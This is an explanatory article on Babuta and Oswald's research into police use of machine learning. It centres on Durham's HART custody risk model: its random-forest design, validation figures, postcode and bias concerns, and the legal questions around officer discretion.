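# Alexander Babuta and Marion Oswald on machine learning in police decision-making

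## The 2018 report, its authors and the decisions it examined

Alexander Babuta, a security researcher, and Marion Oswald, an academic lawyer, have written since 2017 about how police forces in England and Wales use machine learning. Much of that work concerns a custody officer's decision, after an arrest, whether to charge the suspect, bail them, release them, or divert them into a scheme that keeps the case out of court. From 2016, custody officers in Durham could also consult a computer model's forecast of whether the suspect would offend again within two years. *Machine Learning Algorithms and Police Decision-Making*, a 45-page report from September 2018, examines such forecasts. Babuta and Oswald wrote it with Christine Rinik, a colleague of Oswald's at the University of Winchester, for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), the London defence and security think tank where Babuta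 then worked.

### What the custody officer decides

The custody officer, usually a sergeant, is responsible for the people in the cells and for what happens to each of them next. In April 2013, custody officers gained the power to decide whether a case was suitable for a conditional caution, which is a formal warning with conditions that the person must keep or risk prosecution. Until then, the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, had to make that decision. Weir and Kilili describe the change in *Checkpoint* (2021).

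A conditional caution is one kind of out-of-court disposal, a way of dealing with an offence without prosecuting it. Sentencing Academy's *Out of Court Disposals* (2023) lists six kinds, including the community resolution, which police use for less serious crime, particularly by first-time offenders. The offender has to accept responsibility, and may then have to apologise to the victim or pay for the damage.

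Durham Constabulary ran a voluntary scheme called Checkpoint, which offered some suspects support and conditions in place of prosecution. Babuta and Oswald write in *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing* (2019) that it aimed to reduce reoffending by addressing the underlying factors that lead people into crime. The force used a model, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), to help decide who could join. Oswald, Grace and colleagues explain in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018) that HART sorted arrested people into high, moderate or low risk of offending within two years, and that a moderate forecast made a suspect eligible. Although the model only advised and the officer decided, someone could therefore lose the chance to avoid prosecution because of a high-risk forecast. Durham no longer uses the tool. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (2026) describes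 HART as "previously developed and used" by the force.

In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, the Cambridge criminologist Lawrence Sherman gave one reason for police to use machine learning, which is that a machine can draw on a hundred thousand custody decisions, more than any single officer could experience. Police tend to talk about workload. Oswald (2022), in *Considering the 'FAT' implications of the use of machine learning*, quotes an interviewee who said, "We struggle to identify the needles in the haystack of truly high-risk," and who hoped that technology would screen out the many low-risk cases that need no priority.

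Eligibility for Checkpoint is a fairly narrow question, but the technique could also be applied to decisions that directly affect a person's liberty. According to ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements*, Sherman told the BBC that the software could help decide how long to hold a suspect and whether to grant bail, again as advice.

### Forecasting people and forecasting places

Oswald defines machine learning as a category of algorithm that improves at a task after exposure to new data. HART's builders gave the software records of about 104,000 past custody events and of what each person did over the next two years. The software found combinations of facts associated with later offending, so the builders did not have to write rules such as "three arrests in a year means high risk". It could then use those patterns to place a newly arrested person in a risk group. Babuta,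 Oswald and Rinik stressed in the 2018 report that such methods yield "probabilistic classifications or predictions, not certainties".

Oswald goes further and doubts that "predicting" is the right word. On her account, the software categorises people by comparing them with selected characteristics of a particular group in the past. The distinction matters because an officer who hears that a man's record resembles the records of people who committed serious offences has learned something about those people, not that the man himself will probably commit one, and still has to ask whether the man is like them in the ways that matter.

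Police had been forecasting where crime would happen for longer than they had been making forecasts about individuals. Predictive mapping relies on the tendency of crime to cluster. A burglary, for example, raises the risk for nearby houses for a while. *Big Data and Policing* (Babuta, 2017) describes how PredPol, an American program, uses the type, location and time of past crimes to mark out boxes 500 feet square where crime is most likely during the next shift. None of those inputs is personal data. A bad forecast may harm residents by sending a patrol to the wrong street or too many patrols to the same one, but it does not assign a score to any named person.

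Babuta and Oswald also found the evidence much clearer for predictive crime mapping than for individual risk assessment. They cite British field trials in which mapping software was around twice as likely to predict the location of future crime as analysts picking hotspots by hand. On risk assessment, decades of research favour statistical forecasts over unstructured professional judgement, at least under controlled conditions. But hardly anyone had studied the algorithms police forces were using, and a tool that sorts a large group fairly well can still be very inaccurate for some people within it.

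They also point to a difficulty that more research would not entirely remove. When police judge someone to be a risk, they usually intervene, so if the person then stays out of trouble, it is hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the intervention worked. A force can partly get round this by testing a model on records from before it came into use, as Durham did, but such a test cannot measure what happens once officers start acting on the forecasts.

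### The work that came before the report

Babuta came to the subject by asking police what technology they wanted. For his 2017 paper he interviewed 25 serving officers and staff from four forces, and five experts from universities and the technology sector, then held a half-day workshop to check the findings. Unisys, an information technology company, supported the research. Most of the paper concerns routine problems, such as databases that cannot exchange data and analysts who spend half their time cleaning up files. But Babuta names predicting risks associated with individuals as one of four priorities for police technology. He expressly sets aside law and ethics as "not a main focus".

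Babuta's early view of HART was favourable. He thought the preliminary results showed a high degree of accuracy, though his figures came from a BBC News story rather than a published evaluation. His main complaint was that the model had too little data, because it used only Durham's own records. A repeat offender who had just moved from another part of the country would look like a first-time offender, so Babuta wanted the model to use national datasets. His more worrying point was that a model trained on past policing will flag people the police have targeted before, and that acting on its forecasts will then produce more of the same records. He suggested that the probation service or the judiciary might be better placed than the police to do this kind of analysis.

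In the same month, September 2017, Oswald and three co-authors, who did not include Babuta, posted the first version of their article on HART. A law journal published it the following year. They explained how the model worked, reported its first validation, and considered how English public law would apply to it. They also proposed a checklist for police algorithms, called ALGO-CARE, and made a legal argument for permitting time-limited trials of unproven tools.

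Two of the article's four authors were assessing their own tool. Geoffrey Barnes, of Cambridge, had built HART. Sheena Urwin had written a Cambridge thesis on the model's accuracy and worked for Durham Constabulary, where she was head of criminal justice according to Routledge, Urwin and Barnes (2018), in *Evidence Based Policing in Durham*. The other two, Jamie Grace of Sheffield Hallam University and Oswald, were academic lawyers.

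I'd not want this to be a reason for throwing the article out.

Insiders had access to figures that no outsider could have got, and they published some unflattering ones, including a fall in the model's accuracy on new records. Oswald and colleagues call the 2016 validation "independent", but the independence they describe is that of the data, which had played no part in building the model, rather than that of an outside evaluator. Babuta and Oswald also drew on the insiders' evidence when they described HART in 2019, citing Urwin's thesis in a footnote.

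Babuta returned to HART in 2018 in *Innocent Until Predicted Guilty*, a short article for RUSI's *Newsbrief*. He still held that algorithms could improve criminal justice decisions, but he now focused mainly on the ethical and legal questions, which he called "at present quite poorly understood".

### How the three authors made the report

The joint report combined the two lines of work. Babuta was a research fellow in RUSI's national security and resilience group. Oswald directed Winchester's Centre for Information Rights, which studies how information law and new technology interact, and Rinik was a senior lecturer in law there. They examined the forecasting of individuals' future offending. Lander (2018), in *Police machine learning may have ‘unintended consequences that are difficult to anticipate’*, notes that they distinguished this from the older practice of mapping.

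Much of the report's content came from a half-day conference and a series of focus groups that RUSI and the Winchester centre held at RUSI in May 2018. According to RUSI, the participants were policymakers and practitioners from government, law enforcement and the wider criminal justice system, and academics, lawyers and people from the private sector.

If none of the police, officials and lawyers in a focus group can point to the rules for trialling a predictive tool, there probably are no clear rules. Discussion can also bring out problems that a statistician working alone would miss, such as what an officer should do when they disagree with the forecast. But focus groups cannot measure how often a model errs or whether officers defer to it, and the participants' views may not be typical of the police service. Some participants had an interest in the technology going ahead. RUSI's list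 of participants does not mention civil liberties groups or people who had been through custody, who might have had different worries.

### What they concluded

The report's central findings mostly concern gaps in research and guidance. In the executive summary, Babuta, Oswald and Rinik write that the use of machine learning to support police decisions in the UK "is in its infancy". They found a lack of research on how algorithms influence officers' decisions in practice. They also found limited evidence on whether the systems worked, whether they were worth the money, how they affected individual rights, and how far they served valid policing aims. Forces had no clear guidance on how to trial such systems, and the report called for this gap to be filled "as a matter of urgency".

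A force needs trials to find out whether a tool works, but without guidance it cannot be sure that its trials comply with data protection and human rights law. In a passage that the University of Winchester quotes, the authors say that police must test new technologies in a controlled way before rolling them out where they could significantly affect people's lives, and that no framework for such tests existed. "Infancy" fairly describes how few forces had such tools, but it may give the impression that there was still time to write the rules before any were used. By the time of the report, HART had already been running in Durham's custody suites for about two years.

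The three authors called for limited, localised trials with proper evaluation and a regulatory framework around them, rather than for police to stop using machine learning. Lander reports one argument for this position, that because the police have a duty to prevent crime and protect victims, they may have a social obligation to try new methods. The argument has some force, but it depends on the method having a reasonable prospect of working, and the authors found only limited evidence of that.

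### The papers that followed

Oswald and Rinik continued the discussion with Petros Terzis in a University of Winchester workshop report, *Shaping the state of machine learning algorithms within policing* (2019). They warned that the technology's complexity could distract people from the roots of the problem they were trying to solve.

Babuta and Oswald carried out a larger study for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body that was reviewing bias in algorithms. The study produced two papers. For the first, in 2019, they interviewed 13 people from law enforcement and five academics and legal experts, and held two roundtables, one of which included civil society organisations. They widened the subject from individual forecasts to include mapping, and made no recommendations. They also asked whether trying to "fix" biased data might distract from the question of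 whether a force should use a predictive system at all. That concern is in some tension with the call for trials.

They kept their proposals for the second paper, RUSI's *Data Analytics and Algorithms in Policing in England and Wales* (2020), which sets out a policy framework. By then the study had drawn on interviews and discussions with over 60 people, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *What next for police technology and ethics* (2020). This was a considerably broader base than the 2018 report had, and it supported the same diagnosis. In a passage that Oswald reproduces, she and Babuta write that police algorithms often lack "a robust empirical evidence base" for their claimed benefits, accuracy or cost-effectiveness.

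Babuta and Oswald's chapter on governance and oversight appeared in 2021 in *Predictive Policing and Artificial Intelligence*, a collection edited by John McDaniel and Ken Pease. Lincoln-Gordon, a serving superintendent, called it a "standout chapter" in a 2025 review for the College of Policing, also titled *Predictive Policing and Artificial Intelligence*. Babuta later wrote a doctoral thesis on the same family of tools. In *Behavioural Analytics in Policing* (2023), Babuta found that the few published evaluations dealt almost entirely with statistical validity, and that research had largely overlooked whether the tools were useful to the officers who had to work with them.

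## How HART made its forecasts and how often they were right

HART sorted arrested people into three risk groups by predicting what new offences the police would record against them over the next 24 months. High risk meant a serious offence, such as murder, wounding, robbery, or a sexual or firearms offence. Moderate risk meant some other offence, and low risk meant none. Urwin (2016) gives the fullest account of the model in her master's thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, which Barnes supervised.

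### How 509 trees produced one forecast

HART's data covered about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. Each event was one arrest and the decision that followed it, so a person arrested five times appears five times. For each event, the software had 34 facts about the suspect, called predictors. According to *Written evidence (NTL0037)*, which the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch submitted to a parliamentary inquiry, 29 of these concerned criminal history, such as the number of past violent offences and the suspect's age at the first one. The other five were age, gender, the number of police intelligence reports about the person, and two variables based on the home postcode.

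"Criminal history" included arrests after which police took no further action. In one of the nine cases Urwin describes in detail, HART's data listed a past murder offence for a 24-year-old man because of one such arrest, on suspicion of attempted murder. HART rated him high risk, but police did not arrest him at all over the next two years.

From these records the software built 509 decision trees, together called a random forest. A decision tree is a chain of questions (is the suspect under 25? was the last arrest within a year?) that ends in one of the three risk groups. The software built each tree from a different random selection of events and predictors, so their forecasts often differ. A new suspect's details go through all 509 trees, each tree casts one vote, and the group with the most votes becomes the forecast. Oswald and colleagues say the model has over 4.2 million decision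 points, or more than 8,000 per tree. Even if the whole model had been published, few people could have worked out from it why a particular suspect was rated high risk.

A group can win without a majority of the votes. In one of Urwin's cases, police had arrested a man of 34 for drink-driving after nearly ten years without an arrest. He got 115 votes for high risk, 196 for moderate and 198 for low, so HART forecast low risk, even though 311 of the 509 trees had put him in a group expected to offend again. Police arrested him 148 days later for arson with intent to endanger life and wounding with intent.

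Urwin picked that case by hand, so it doesn't show how common near-ties were. In another case, which she drew at random, 454 trees voted low and police arrested the man for rape 87 days later. HART had data only on his current arrest, because his earlier offences had happened outside Durham's area. An officer who received only the word "low" could not have told these two forecasts apart. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* criticises such cut-offs as arbitrary and favours giving practitioners a probability, though it concedes that they may find a probability harder to interpret.

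### Choosing which mistakes to make

A serious offence followed only about one arrest in nine, so a model built only to maximise accuracy would probably have rated few people high risk. Durham considered some mistakes much worse than others. The worst was a high-risk false negative, in which HART rates a person low risk and police then record a serious offence by that person. The opposite mistake is a high-risk false positive, in which HART rates a person high risk and police then record no offence by that person.

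Builders of a random forest can set the relative weight of each kind of error before they grow the trees. Durham chose weights that would give few future serious offenders a low rating, and accepted more false alarms. The finished model rated 16.7% of the events in its own data as high risk, although only 11.2% led to a serious offence.

Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what happens to the people in the high-risk group. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* argues that false alarms are easier to accept when a high score brings extra protection for a possible victim than when it leads to detention. In Durham, a high score made a person ineligible for Checkpoint.

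### The test on arrests from 2013

The software tested each of HART's trees on records held back from that tree, and estimated from this that 68.5% of forecasts were right. In a harder test, Urwin ran the finished model on all 14,882 custody events from 2013. Checked against police records for the following 24 months, 62.8% of those forecasts were right.

The table gives her results as shares of all the 2013 events. Correct forecasts run diagonally from top left to bottom right.

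| HART's forecast | Serious offence on record | Only a less serious offence | No offence on record | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.26% | 10.01% | 2.23% | 18.49% |
| Moderate | 4.88% | 32.53% | 13.55% | 50.95% |
| Low | 0.73% | 5.81% | 24.02% | 30.55% |
| All | 11.86% | 48.35% | 39.79% | 100% |

HART did worst at predicting serious offences, which was its main purpose. It rated as high risk only 52.75% of the people who turned out to be so, compared with 72.6% in the earlier estimate. Of its roughly 2,750 high-risk forecasts, 931 (33.8%) were followed by a recorded serious offence. That is nearly three times the rate among all arrests, so the forecast was informative, but an officer who took "high risk" to mean "will probably commit a serious offence" would usually have been wrong.

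More than half of the high-risk forecasts, about 1,490, were for people who went on to commit a less serious offence. Durham's police force had designed Checkpoint for moderate-risk suspects like these. If Checkpoint and HART had both been running in 2013, HART's forecasts would have excluded about a fifth of all moderate-risk suspects from the scheme.

An officer could learn little from a moderate forecast about whether a serious offence was coming. One followed 9.6% of moderate forecasts, not far below the 11.9% for all arrests. The model's own data had suggested 4.6%. Of the people who went on to a recorded serious offence, HART had rated 108 low risk and about 726 moderate. Durham had weighted the model's errors mainly to prevent these low ratings, but the moderate ones were much more common, and a moderate rating was the one that made a person eligible for Checkpoint.

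Urwin reasonably defends the overall result, noting that forecasting models nearly always lose accuracy on new data. A similar model for people on probation in the United States had lost 8.3 percentage points, compared with HART's 5.7. Recorded violence and sexual offences were also rising in Durham, so the model was applying patterns from 2008 to 2012 to a somewhat different period.

She is also wrong that HART responded to the more serious offending by becoming more cautious. The trees did not change after they were built, and each forecast used only what the force knew at the time of the arrest. If HART rated more people high in 2013, the reason must be in the records of the people police arrested that year.

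The two sets of data were also not entirely separate. The high-risk group in 2013 had an average of about 22 earlier custody events, so many of the same people must appear in both sets. A robbery in 2014 could count as the outcome of both an arrest in late 2012 and another in 2013. This overlap probably made the model look slightly more accurate than it was.

### Where the 98% and the 88% came from

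A 2017 BBC news story, *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions*, reported that HART's low-risk forecasts were accurate 98% of the time and its high-risk forecasts 88% of the time. But in the ordinary sense of "accurate", the figures were 78.6% and 33.8%.

The published figures of 98% and 88% match the rates at which HART avoided its two most extreme errors. Of about 4,550 low forecasts, 108 (2.4%) preceded a recorded serious offence, leaving 97.6%, which rounds to 98%. Of about 2,750 high forecasts, 332 (12.1%) preceded no recorded offence, leaving 88%. This method counts a high forecast as a success even if police later arrested the person only for shoplifting.

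Barnes was more careful in the University of Cambridge feature on HART, calling the system "98% accurate at avoiding this most dangerous form of error". The same article gave its overall accuracy as around 63%. The 98% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 88% of all arrests in 2013 led to no recorded serious offence within two years, so rating every suspect low risk would have scored 88% on the same measure. It is better to say that serious offences were about a fifth as common in the low-risk group as among arrested people generally, which is still a useful result.

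### Arrests standing in for offences

All these figures treat an arrest in Durham's own records as an offence. None of Urwin's three high-risk false negatives ended in a conviction for the serious offence that made the forecast "wrong". Police took no further action over the rape arrest, or over the arrest of a 17-year-old for sexual offences against a child, and a court acquitted the man with 198 low votes. Urwin counts three high forecasts as correct, but two of them rested on robbery arrests that police also dropped, while the third man was convicted of murder.

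An arrest without a conviction does not show that the person was innocent, and a serious sexual offence in particular may have occurred even if the case was dropped. Nine cases, three of them hand-picked, are also not enough to estimate a rate. But they do show that HART came closer to forecasting whether the police would arrest a person again than whether that person would commit a crime.

The records also missed offences. HART rated a 21-year-old man high risk, and over the next two years he received a caution for criminal damage, after attending a police station voluntarily, and a fixed penalty from a neighbouring force for being drunk and disorderly. Urwin's data still recorded him as a high-risk false positive, with no new offence in that time, because neither offence had led to an arrest in Durham.

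### Postcodes, profiles and police attention

A model trained to predict arrests also learns any unevenness in whom the police arrest. Babuta and Oswald quote an officer who said that police stop and search young black men more often than young white men because of human bias, and that this bias then enters the data. They add that people from disadvantaged backgrounds tend to use public services more, so the police often hold more information about them, and a model may rate them as higher risk because of it.

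Durham's two postcode variables brought this problem directly into HART. One recorded which of the county's most common postcode districts the suspect lived in. The other was a code from Mosaic, a marketing product from the data company Experian that sorts households into types. Big Brother Watch found that its categories included "Asian Heritage", "Disconnected Youth" and "Low Income Workers". Experian described the last group as "heavy TV viewers". The force paid Experian £45,913, including £25,913 for the Mosaic data.

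HART's developers told Parliament, in a passage quoted by the BBC, that living in a given postcode "has no direct impact on the result", because the model combines it with all the other predictors. This answer is weak because a predictor can affect the result through such combinations, so two suspects with identical records could get different forecasts because of where they lived. The obvious check would have been to rebuild the model without the postcodes and see how much accuracy it lost. Durham seems to have accepted part of the criticism, since Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing* notes that some of the postcode information was being removed.

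Urwin suggested that racial bias might not be such a concern in Durham, where 97% of arrestees were white. That reduces the number of people such bias could affect, but it does not protect the other 3%, and their small number would make it hard to tell whether HART made more mistakes about them. In a county like Durham, bias against poor neighbourhoods may have been the more serious risk. Urwin's validation did not compare error rates between ethnic groups or between postcodes.

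The developers also warned of the feedback loop that Babuta had described in 2017. Fair Trials, a criminal justice campaign group, quotes them in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* as saying that HART's use of postcodes could create this loop if police targeted the areas with the highest forecasts.

HART was meant to inform decisions about people already in custody and would not by itself have directed patrols, so a feedback loop looks more likely to have come through its use of intelligence reports. HART used the number of reports on a person, regardless of their reliability. The average was under 2 for people in the low group, 47 in the moderate group and 71 in the high group. Urwin expected that a forecast would draw more police attention to the most dangerous suspects. More attention tends to produce more reports, which could help to raise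 the person's forecast at the next arrest.

The most useful point in Babuta and Oswald's 2019 paper is that bias can enter at several stages, not only through the data. It can enter when a force decides which problem to solve, and they note that special government funds for "digital transformation" gave forces a reason to prefer a digital answer. It can enter during testing, when a good overall accuracy rate hides many false alarms about one group, and during use, for instance when staff take "low risk" to mean that a person needs no help. Babuta and Oswald also foresaw a legal difficulty for anyone challenging HART as discriminatory. The claimant would have to show less favourable treatment, which is complicated when the treatment consists of not being offered a place on Checkpoint.

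### HART against the officers

Barnes compared HART's forecasts with those of custody officers for people who came into custody between September 2016 and October 2017, because a test on old records cannot show whether a model is better than the people it advises. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reported preliminary results in which HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%.

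Barnes wrote that the algorithm did "noticeably better". That is a generous description of a 1.6-point lead in overall accuracy, and Thompson gives no sample size, so readers can't judge whether the lead could be chance. HART's advantage was clearer in its low-risk forecasts, which were right 78.8% of the time, against 66.5% for the officers. Oswald and colleagues had found early on that HART and the officers agreed in only a little over half of cases, so the two must have made many different mistakes despite their similar overall accuracy.

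According to Thompson, HART had identified as high risk 89.8% of the people who came back into custody for a serious offence. This published figure is hard to believe, because the 2013 figure was 52.75% and is unlikely to have risen so far while overall accuracy fell by nine points. More plausibly, 89.8% is the share whom HART did not rate low risk, for which the 2013 figure would be 94%. If so, the 89.8% figure has the same problem as the 98% figure.

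Only a full study could settle the matter. Thompson reported in January 2022 that Barnes was expected to publish one, but none seems to have appeared. In 2026, *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* still relied on the 2018 article and the Cambridge feature to describe the model.

Random guessing among HART's three categories would be right about 33% of the time, so Fair Trials, which wants a ban on such tools, was wrong to call 53.8% accuracy no better than flipping a coin. Predicting "moderate" for every suspect is a tougher benchmark, since it would have been right 48% of the time in 2013. HART beat that by more than 14 points on the 2013 data. If the mix of outcomes was similar in 2016–17, HART beat it by only five or six points in that period, and the officers beat it by about four. Fair Trials was still right that 53.8% is a poor result for such an elaborate system.

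### How many people it assessed, and why it stopped

Fair Trials learned through a freedom-of-information request that Durham had used HART to assess 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021, many of them more than once. It gives the total as 22,265 assessments, but the published categories (12,262 moderate, 7,111 low and 3,292 high) add up to 22,665, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. Despite the difference of 400, roughly one assessment in seven was high.

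The figures do not show how many people with high ratings were charged and prosecuted, and Durham has not released data on what happened after the assessments. Fair Trials infers that they were likely to have been, and some no doubt were, but police often drop a case whatever the forecast. In Urwin's examples, police took no further action on the original arrest for three of the six suspects HART rated high. HART also ran for some time before its forecasts could influence decisions. Urwin wrote in December 2016 that custody staff still could not see the forecasts, and in the 2017 BBC story she expected the tool to go live within two or three months.

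It is also uncertain when Durham stopped using HART. Thompson reports that, according to the force, it did so in September 2020, after the research project ended. Fair Trials says the force continued until 2021, and *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* dates its use from 2018 to 2021. The force's date is more precise, but if it is right, it is unclear why the freedom-of-information figures run into 2021.

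Durham's stated reason was "the resources required to constantly refine and refresh the model" in line with proper ethical and legal oversight. Fair Trials observed that police usually justify such systems as saving money and time. Urwin had already raised the cost of rebuilding the model in 2016, after seeing how far its accuracy fell on a single new year of arrests, and Barnes had said that a tool like HART would need frequent refreshing with recent data.

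## Whether the officer still makes the decision

Babuta, Oswald and Rinik accepted in the 2018 report that a custody officer could use a forecast as advice, provided that the officer was free to disregard it and was accountable for the outcome. These conditions are easy to write into a policy, but it is harder to tell whether the officer is really deciding. An officer who thinks about a forecast and agrees with it may leave the same record as one who simply copies it.

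English administrative law controls how public bodies use their powers, and its rules developed around human decision-makers. Oswald (2018), in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, argued that three of these rules could also govern decisions that people make with an algorithm's help.

### Reasons, and the gist of the case

Under the first rule, a person has a right to know the "gist" of the case against them, so that they can reply before the decision is made. The courts have avoided imposing a general duty to give reasons afterwards, but Oswald sees a strong case for giving reasons when someone's liberty is at stake. The reasons must be clear enough to leave no substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker got the law wrong.

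Urwin describes a 24-year-old man whose dropped arrest appeared in HART's data as a murder. Suppose an officer had relied on his high-risk forecast to refuse him a place on Checkpoint. The man could have explained the murder entry, but only if the officer had mentioned it instead of just telling him he was "high risk".

The officer could not easily have known whether the entry mattered. Each of HART's 4.2 million decision points depends on the ones before it in the same tree, so a murder entry has no fixed weight. One tree might check for it only if the suspect is under 25 and was in custody within the past year, while another might never check for it. Because the forecast combines the votes of 509 trees, even publishing the model would not give a suspect a short explanation of their result.

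Durham had been open about its method, its input data and its first validation, but Oswald doubted that an "information dump" would meet the needs of an officer or a suspect. She quotes a report in which Barnes and a colleague, describing a similar model in Philadelphia, present the huge number of paths as a strength because the other trees can outvote one that goes wrong. But having so many paths also makes the forecast hard to explain.

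Oswald suggests that "counterfactual" methods might supply the gist. In the 24-year-old's case, someone would delete the murder entry, run the model again and see whether "high" became "moderate". A police data scientist told Babuta that, with another force's machine-learning model, the team could see how much each variable mattered but not whether it pushed a score up or down. To find out, they would have had to rerun the model with some variables left out. Such tests would improve on a bare label, but they can still mislead, because deleting two entries together may change a forecast when deleting either one alone does not.

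The statisticians Richard Berk and Justin Bleich, who study crime forecasting, question the value of explaining why someone was forecast high or low risk, and asked what a judge would do with the explanation. Oswald replies that the judge needs it to find out whether something has gone wrong, and the murder entry is the kind of mistake she means.

### Relevant facts and the right question

The second rule requires officials to consider what is relevant and ignore what is not. In one case, the courts held that a Home Secretary should not have considered public demands and newspaper campaigns when he set the minimum term for two boys convicted of murder.

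Statisticians use "relevant" differently. Berk once wrote that if shoe size helped to predict reoffending, a model could include it, and the reason it helped would not matter. Oswald assumes he was partly joking, but the example shows a real disagreement. A custody officer could not lawfully refuse someone a place on Checkpoint because of their shoe size, so it is hard to see why the officer could rely on a forecast that took it into account.

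In Durham the practical question was whether to use postcodes and Experian's marketing data. Oswald thought courts would probably tolerate a predictor if its link to the purpose of the decision was explainable and unbiased. She added that accuracy might not be a public body's overriding concern, and that the body could have good reasons to drop a predictor even if the forecasts got worse. Grace, who had co-written the HART article, reported in *'Algorithmic impropriety' in UK policing?* (2019) that the Experian data was no longer in the model, but called criticism of the data "perhaps overblown" and suggested that more accurate decisions would be a worthy compromise. That argument depends on the data having made HART more accurate, which the published validation did not test.

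The officer also has to consider relevant facts that the model lacks. An officer might know that the suspect has just found work, has a serious mental illness or is involved with organised crime. Oswald says that officers must be allowed, and expected, to consider such facts and to record how they did so.

Even a perfect forecast may not tell an officer what he needs to know to decide on bail, although Sherman had suggested that the software could help with that decision. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a custody officer deciding whether to release someone after charge must ask whether there are reasonable grounds for believing that detention is necessary, for example to prevent an offence. HART forecast what would happen over two years, and a man may well be arrested again in that time without there being any need to keep him in a cell until his first court hearing.

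### Following the forecast too closely

The third rule is against fettering discretion, which means binding oneself in advance when the law requires a judgement on the individual case. A public body may have a general policy, but it must be willing to listen to someone who has a reason to be treated differently. Oswald warns that staff who rely unthinkingly on their force's own model may break this rule. If an outside company runs the model, staff may be handing that company a decision the law gave to them.

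Checkpoint came close to taking the decision away from the officer because it was meant for people with a moderate-risk forecast. If Durham had applied that condition without exceptions, HART's forecast would have determined who was eligible, whatever the officer thought. To keep making the decision, the officer needed the power to admit, say, a high-risk suspect who had just started drug treatment.

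By contrast, the psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl argue that when a formula and a person make different predictions from the same facts, the decision should follow whichever method is more accurate, which is usually the formula. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the school cannot both admit and reject him. Oswald finds this argument hard to dispute as far as it goes, but she points out that officers and algorithms seldom have the same facts, and that a forecast is rarely the only ground for a decision. A dental school might knowingly admit a student who is likely to struggle because it wants more students from deprived backgrounds. That decision would not necessarily be wrong even if the student did struggle.

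### Whether people get an easier ride

One objection is that this holds algorithms to a higher standard than people, since we often follow a doctor's advice without asking for every step of the reasoning. Oswald answers that we trust doctors because of the system around them. They train for years, answer to a regulator, and have to tell patients about the diagnosis and its uncertainties. Judges' decisions can likewise be appealed. She argues that the law would apply the same standard to an algorithm-assisted decision, adapted to the way people make such decisions.

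She also questions a study often used to illustrate human weakness, in which judges made more favourable decisions after a meal break. Critics have suggested that the order of the cases could explain the pattern. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* still cites the study as evidence that human decisions are inconsistent.

Oswald's answer works better for doctors and judges than for custody officers. A suspect whom an officer left out of Checkpoint had no ordinary right of appeal, and Oswald accepts that the reasons people give afterwards may only partly match their real ones. A force can also run a model on thousands of old cases and count its mistakes, which is much harder with an officer. But a lawyer or supervisor can ask an officer why they refused a particular suspect, and press for a better answer.

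### The 888 blind forecasts

Before Durham's officers could see HART's forecasts, the force compared them with the officers' own. Urwin describes the exercise, which ran from 20 September to 9 November 2016. For each suspect, custody officers said whether they expected police in Durham to arrest the person for a new offence within two years, and whether any such offence would be serious. Their answers amounted to a forecast of high, moderate or low risk, and HART made its own forecast for the same person.

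Across 888 cases, the officers and HART agreed 56.2% of the time. The officers chose "moderate" in 63.5% of cases, against 56.6% for HART.

That level of agreement is lower than it sounds. If HART and the officers had made their forecasts independently, each using the three labels as often as they actually did, they would have agreed about 45% of the time by chance. They disagreed most about the most important category, high risk. HART put 134 suspects in it and the officers put 57, but only 14 people were on both lists.

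Urwin observes that officers seemed reluctant to use the high-risk category. They may have been, but Durham had deliberately weighted HART to give more high ratings, and nobody had asked the officers to favour high ratings too. Part of the gap between the officers' ratings and HART's therefore reflects a choice about which errors to risk, and would have appeared even if their estimates of each suspect's risk had been the same.

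She also thinks officers' decisions are probably inconsistent, because so many officers work in the custody suites and turnover is high. The exercise could not test this, since it recorded only one officer's forecast for each suspect. To measure consistency, Durham would have needed several officers to assess the same suspects.

The comparison also cannot show how officers behave once they have seen a forecast, because it was deliberately hidden from them. An officer who thinks "moderate" may keep that view after seeing "high", or may change it. The officers were also only making predictions, which did not affect what happened to the suspect, and nobody would blame an officer for a wrong answer.

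### Officers who could see the scores

*Algorithmic policing* (Marciniak, 2022) comes closer to the real situation. It draws on interviews in 2018 with seven people at a medium-sized English force that gave its officers automated risk scores for suspects and convicted offenders. The officers still used their own judgement. They filtered the list to suit their work, opened the case files behind high scores and kept other priorities, such as persistent disorder in the town centre. One chief inspector described removing a woman from a most-wanted list. Her score had jumped after police arrested her with more than 20 other people in a murder inquiry, although they never charged her.

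The same chief inspector feared that something terrible would happen and someone would point out that the warning had been on the system. This fear encourages officers to act on high scores, because an officer who does so can point to the score if things go badly, while one who ignores it has to defend a personal judgement. Police guidance, which Oswald quotes, advises against blaming officers for a bad outcome if the decision was reasonable at the time, but this evidently did not reassure the chief inspector.

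Marciniak's interviewees were keen users of the system, so they probably knew its faults better than most of their colleagues. The model was also much simpler than HART. It relied on the timing, number and type of a person's offences, and officers could usually work out from the files why a score was high. A busy custody sergeant who had only HART's one-word forecast would probably not check it as carefully.

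For the first part of his doctoral thesis, Babuta interviewed seven senior officers and other experienced practitioners. Several worried that scores would undermine professional judgement, and a chief superintendent said that officers had been anxious about what would happen if they disagreed with the algorithm. Babuta then evaluated an eight-month pilot in one of England's largest forces, which gave officers who supervise known offenders a new dashboard. It showed a harm score, which summarised a person's existing record, and a separate machine-learning forecast of whether their offending would become more serious.

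None of the nine constables and sergeants who answered the survey found either part useful or used the harm score regularly. One constable said the system took several minutes to load a single person, and another found about 900 high-scoring offenders in one area, far too many to review. A sergeant complained that the system missed young people who were already under supervision because of the risk they posed.

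Both inspectors who answered found the system useful. One described it as "a tool to justify de-selections", meaning decisions to stop actively supervising someone. So the scores could affect what happened to people even though the officers dealing with those people largely ignored the dashboard. The inspectors had been more involved in planning the project, and Babuta suggests they had an incentive to present it as a success.

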